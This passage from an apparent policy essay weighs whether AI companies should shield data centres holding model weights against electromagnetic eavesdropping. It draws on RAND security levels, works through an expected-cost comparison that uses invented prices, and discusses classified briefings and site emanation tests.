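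American policy on classified information comes closer to requiring a demonstrated threat. According to the checklist on STIG Viewer, inspectors consider TEMPEST at all overseas locations but only at selected ones in the continental United States. The case for requiring a demonstrated threat is about priorities as well as money. RAND's experts rated bribery a 4 even for criminal groups, so a security team that spends its time on shielded rooms may be neglecting the risk from people with access to the weights. RAND generally advised companies to finish one security level before spending on the next.

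A company that adopted this rule would have less evidence to apply it to than the government that wrote it. Agencies can see secret evidence, so they can count an operation as demonstrated once someone has noticed and recorded it. The earlier figures give that a probability of 0.24, so an agency would learn of its first case after about four operations on average. A company that relies on public evidence would learn of its first case after about 21. Both averages assume independent operations, and if one policy kept all the files closed, the company could wait indefinitely.

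The remaining rule is to compare the cost of acting now with the cost of acting later, and to act now on whatever will be hard to change. Planners can use it without agreeing on how capable foreign intelligence services are, because a rough probability is often enough to make the choice. RAND advises companies to finish one security level at a time, but it makes a similar exception for a company that needs to climb several levels in a few years. Such a company should start early on measures that take a long time. Thiergart and colleagues organised their whole draft around the same idea. They want a laboratory to be able to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is too little time to redesign a building.

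A drawback of this rule is that people can present almost any security project as urgent by pointing out that it takes years. Contractors who build shielded rooms, and some of the security companies that contribute to draft standards, stand to gain if planners accept that argument. The specification might also change, and a company that shields early could end up with an expensive room that doesn't meet the final standard.

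### Shielding a new data centre

A company about to build a data centre in the United States might have to decide whether to shield the part that will hold its best models.

A planner who assumes an NSA-grade opponent would shield the room now, to the full NSA specification. NSA mostly used emanations alongside implants, so such an opponent would probably also try to get a device inside. Shielding would block a reflector or a radio implant in the room, but not an implant that sent data out over the network, so the company would also have to inspect incoming equipment. At SL5, RAND recommends checking every device in the isolated network for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables, perhaps weekly.

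A planner who requires a demonstrated threat before shielding a site would leave one in Ohio unshielded, unless there were a reason for concern such as a foreign consulate next door. The same planner might shield an identical site overseas.

To apply the rule on cost and reversibility, the planner needs prices. The following are invented.

| Option | Cost now | Further cost if the company later needs shielding |
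|---|---|---|
| Shield during construction | $20 million | None |
| Prepare for shielding (stronger floors, spare space, few openings in the walls) | $3 million | $40 million |
| Do nothing | None | $150 million, including lost computing while the halls are shut |

Let *p* be the chance that the company will later decide it needs shielding. The expected cost in millions of dollars is 20 for shielding now, 3 + 40*p* for preparing, and 150*p* for doing nothing. Preparing is cheaper than doing nothing if *p* is above 3/110, or about 3 per cent, and cheaper than shielding now if *p* is below 17/40, or about 43 per cent. A planner who put the chance at 5 per cent and one who put it at 40 per cent would disagree strongly about foreign capabilities, but both would choose to prepare.

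This comparison leaves out the damage an opponent might do before the company adds the shielding. At *p* = 10 per cent, preparing has an expected cost of $7 million, $13 million less than shielding now. If a successful theft would cost $2 billion, an increase of 0.65 percentage points in the chance of theft during the unshielded years would cancel that saving (13/2,000). A planner who thinks that emanations could reveal at most a key, and that the opponent would still need the encrypted file, might put the increase well below that. Someone who expects the building to hold the world's most valuable model for ten years might put it higher.

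The company can usually replace racks when it replaces the computers inside them, so it can wait to buy shielded ones until the standard settles. It can't move the building, but distance from public ground costs almost nothing if the company plans for it when buying the land.

A company could also shield less of its site. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes small facilities with limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. According to the report, organisations could build them today with proven technology, though the restrictions would make them unsuitable for general use. The company could run its most sensitive model in one such facility, leave the rest of the site as an ordinary data centre, and spend the savings on protecting the rooms where it keeps its keys and the offices where its researchers work.

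### Cleared briefings and tests of the site

A government briefing would remove the last step in the disclosure chain, because officials can describe operations that have not been made public. If the officials said they knew of none, that would be stronger evidence than public silence. Assuming a 0.24 chance that any one operation had been noticed and recorded, their answer would lower the probability of a single operation from 50 to 43 per cent. It would lower the probability of twenty independent operations from 50 to less than 1 per cent. But a service would probably use similar methods each time, and victims who missed the first operation would tend to miss the rest, as American inspectors did with the Moscow typewriters, so the true figure for twenty operations would be higher.

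The most useful thing a briefing could provide is probably the amount by which a rack must weaken a signal. The SL5 draft leaves that figure open, and officials with access to current TEMPEST instructions could supply it without discussing any operation. Thiergart and colleagues list information-sharing arrangements and classified contracts among the ways companies might work with the government, though mainly as a way of vetting staff. Executives who hear a briefing can't repeat it to uncleared engineers or shareholders, so they may have to ask for the money without giving the reason.

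A company can test its own site for revealing emanations without anyone's permission. It has its computers repeat a known pattern of work while engineers search for that pattern with receivers around the building, at the fence, and on the power and network lines leaving the site. If they find it, the company has a vulnerability, whether or not any state has noticed.

If the engineers detect nothing at the fence, they still need a safety margin. Suppose they can detect the pattern only up to 10 metres from the wall, and the fence is 100 metres from it. In open space, the signal at the fence has a hundredth of the power it has at 10 metres. An opponent with the same receiver could make up for this by averaging 100 times as many repetitions, so the margin is smaller than it looks if the machines perform the same calculation all day. The engineers should also repeat the test after each change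 of hardware.

Tests tend to find accidents more often than espionage. Many classified American networks that are supposed to be isolated from the internet run software that constantly attempts to connect to it. One expert told RAND that such networks made unintended connections about 300 times a year.
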